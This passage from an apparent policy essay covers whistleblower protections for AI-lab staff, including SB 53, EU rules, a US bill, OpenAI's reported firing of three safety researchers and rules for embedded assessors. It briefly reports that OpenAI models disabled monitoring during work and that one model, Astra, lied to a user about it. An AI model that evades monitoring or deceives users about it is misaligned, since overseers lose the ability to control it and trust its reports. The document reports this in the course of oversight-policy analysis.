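| Board member | A director can question management straight away | Probably, if a director counts as a person with authority over the employee |
| State attorney general or a federal authority | Officials can demand documents | Yes |
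| Outside evaluator | The evaluator can look for evidence in the company's systems | None for the disclosure itself |
| Journalist | Publication can force the company to respond | None for the disclosure itself |

Anonymity protects employees less when specialists are spread across development teams, because if only three people ran the biology test, their manager can guess who complained. The quarterly deadline is also too slow for a launch two weeks away, so the tester would do better to write to a director. OpenAI could make that easier by naming Kolter, the SSC's chair, as someone any employee may contact directly.

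California's Office of Emergency Services isn't on SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures, although developers send their incident reports there. A tester who told that office about a danger, without alleging any breach of the law, might not be protected, so the Attorney General is a safer choice.

### European rules and the federal bill

The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. They can go to an authority without telling the company first. If the company then punishes them, it has to prove it had another reason. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities don't act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office has an online tool for anonymous tips.

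The directive covers breaches of law, so a danger that involves no breach may fall outside it. This gap matters less for the largest models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a badly flawed assessment could be a breach. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a tip, but would probably find it hard to use European law to challenge a dismissal.

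The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. Under the bill, employees could take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Twenty-two groups endorsed the bill in a letter, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage current and former staff from speaking up. By June 2026 the bill had not left committee, according to LegisLetter. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

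### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. All three had recently expressed alarm publicly about AI. In September Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 per cent, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

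OpenAI's investigation reportedly began with a suspected leak. An article in September had described a design used in Astra that improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* says OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set messages on the Signal app to disappear. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, says the company called them to simultaneous meetings a week later and dismissed them.

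OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, it alleged "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It later alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details publicly, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

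The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and he says the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody specified what he had said or when, or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really dismissed because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers' open letter says Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

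Both sides may be describing some of the same conversations. If Greenblatt was the outsider OpenAI had in mind, a message to him could have been part of Korbak's work with METR, a leak of a valuable design, or both. Determining which would require seeing the messages and the rules in force at the time. OpenAI has reason to protect its designs, and disappearing messages make any investigation harder, though people who worry about security often use them. The company may also have legal reasons for not publishing its evidence. But it could give the three researchers a written explanation privately, and they say it hasn't.

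OpenAI had dismissed researchers over alleged leaks before, firing Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner says he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He says the leak was a pretext and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board, a claim that thezvi considers credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. An employee thinking of writing to a director would want to know whether Aschenbrenner was fired for going to the board.

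SB 53 might give the three researchers only limited protection. The law doesn't name METR as a recipient of protected reports, so their conversations with it would not count. Korbak's warnings to his managers could count if he had reasonable cause to believe that the loss of monitoring created a specific and substantial danger. A general worry about where model design is heading might not be specific enough.

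The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's directors and safety committees on 8 October that the company's handling of the dismissals was discouraging their former colleagues from speaking openly. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations. It has since disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring while working, and in one case Astra reportedly lied to the user about doing so. These cases support the researchers' concern about monitoring but are not evidence of why OpenAI dismissed them.

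The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and the cautious ones will avoid outsiders altogether. Anthropic's rule that its staff can't share model architecture with METR is clearer. A similar rule at OpenAI might well have barred sharing the design details it was worried about, but employees would have known in advance.

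### When an employee talks to an assessor

In November OpenAI published protocols for its embedded assessors, including rules on conversations with staff. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo Research needs either OpenAI's formal attestation or independent confirmation before it can publish what an employee says.

An engineer might tell Apollo that someone switched off the monitoring of a training run for a weekend. If Apollo can see the monitoring records and finds the gap, it can publish the finding, subject to OpenAI's redactions. If it can't see them, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the engineer said.

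The rule guards against rumours, but when someone asks for an attestation, the company learns that somebody has talked. If only four engineers worked that weekend, OpenAI could probably guess who it was. An engineer who isn't on OpenAI's approved list is even less protected, because the company hears about the conversation beforehand.

Independent confirmation also depends on access that OpenAI controls. The company can withhold information for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally, but the usefulness of that process depends largely on how often OpenAI uses it.

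Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo could use that right to publish how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI refused. OpenAI could also let Apollo take an employee's account to the SSC without naming the employee. The committee is already due to receive Transluce's unredacted findings, and its members could ask for the monitoring records themselves.

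### Warnings that never come

Whether anyone reports a problem depends on who happens to see it and how much that person is willing to risk. Suppose, for illustration, that five people see the same fault and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it outside their team. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵). If a colleague's dismissal halves each person's willingness, the chance falls to about 23 per cent. Fear is a common-cause failure because a single dismissal can deter all five from reporting.

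Acting together reduces the risk to each employee. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of the staff at frontier developers. The petition shows that many insiders are worried, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is safe to release. A catastrophic-risk team has to assess every major model, including those no employee has raised concerns about.

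Public warnings also tend to come after the decisions they concern. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities when he resigned, and the Financial Times covered the end of the Preparedness team after it had reportedly happened. Such warnings may influence the next decision or help an investigator, but a check before deployment has to produce a finding while the company can still act on it.

Even perfect legal protection wouldn't help if employees don't recognise a problem when they see it. The OpenAI responders who advised in June 2026 that the cyber evaluation could continue had misjudged the danger, and as far as anyone outside knows, they were not afraid to speak.
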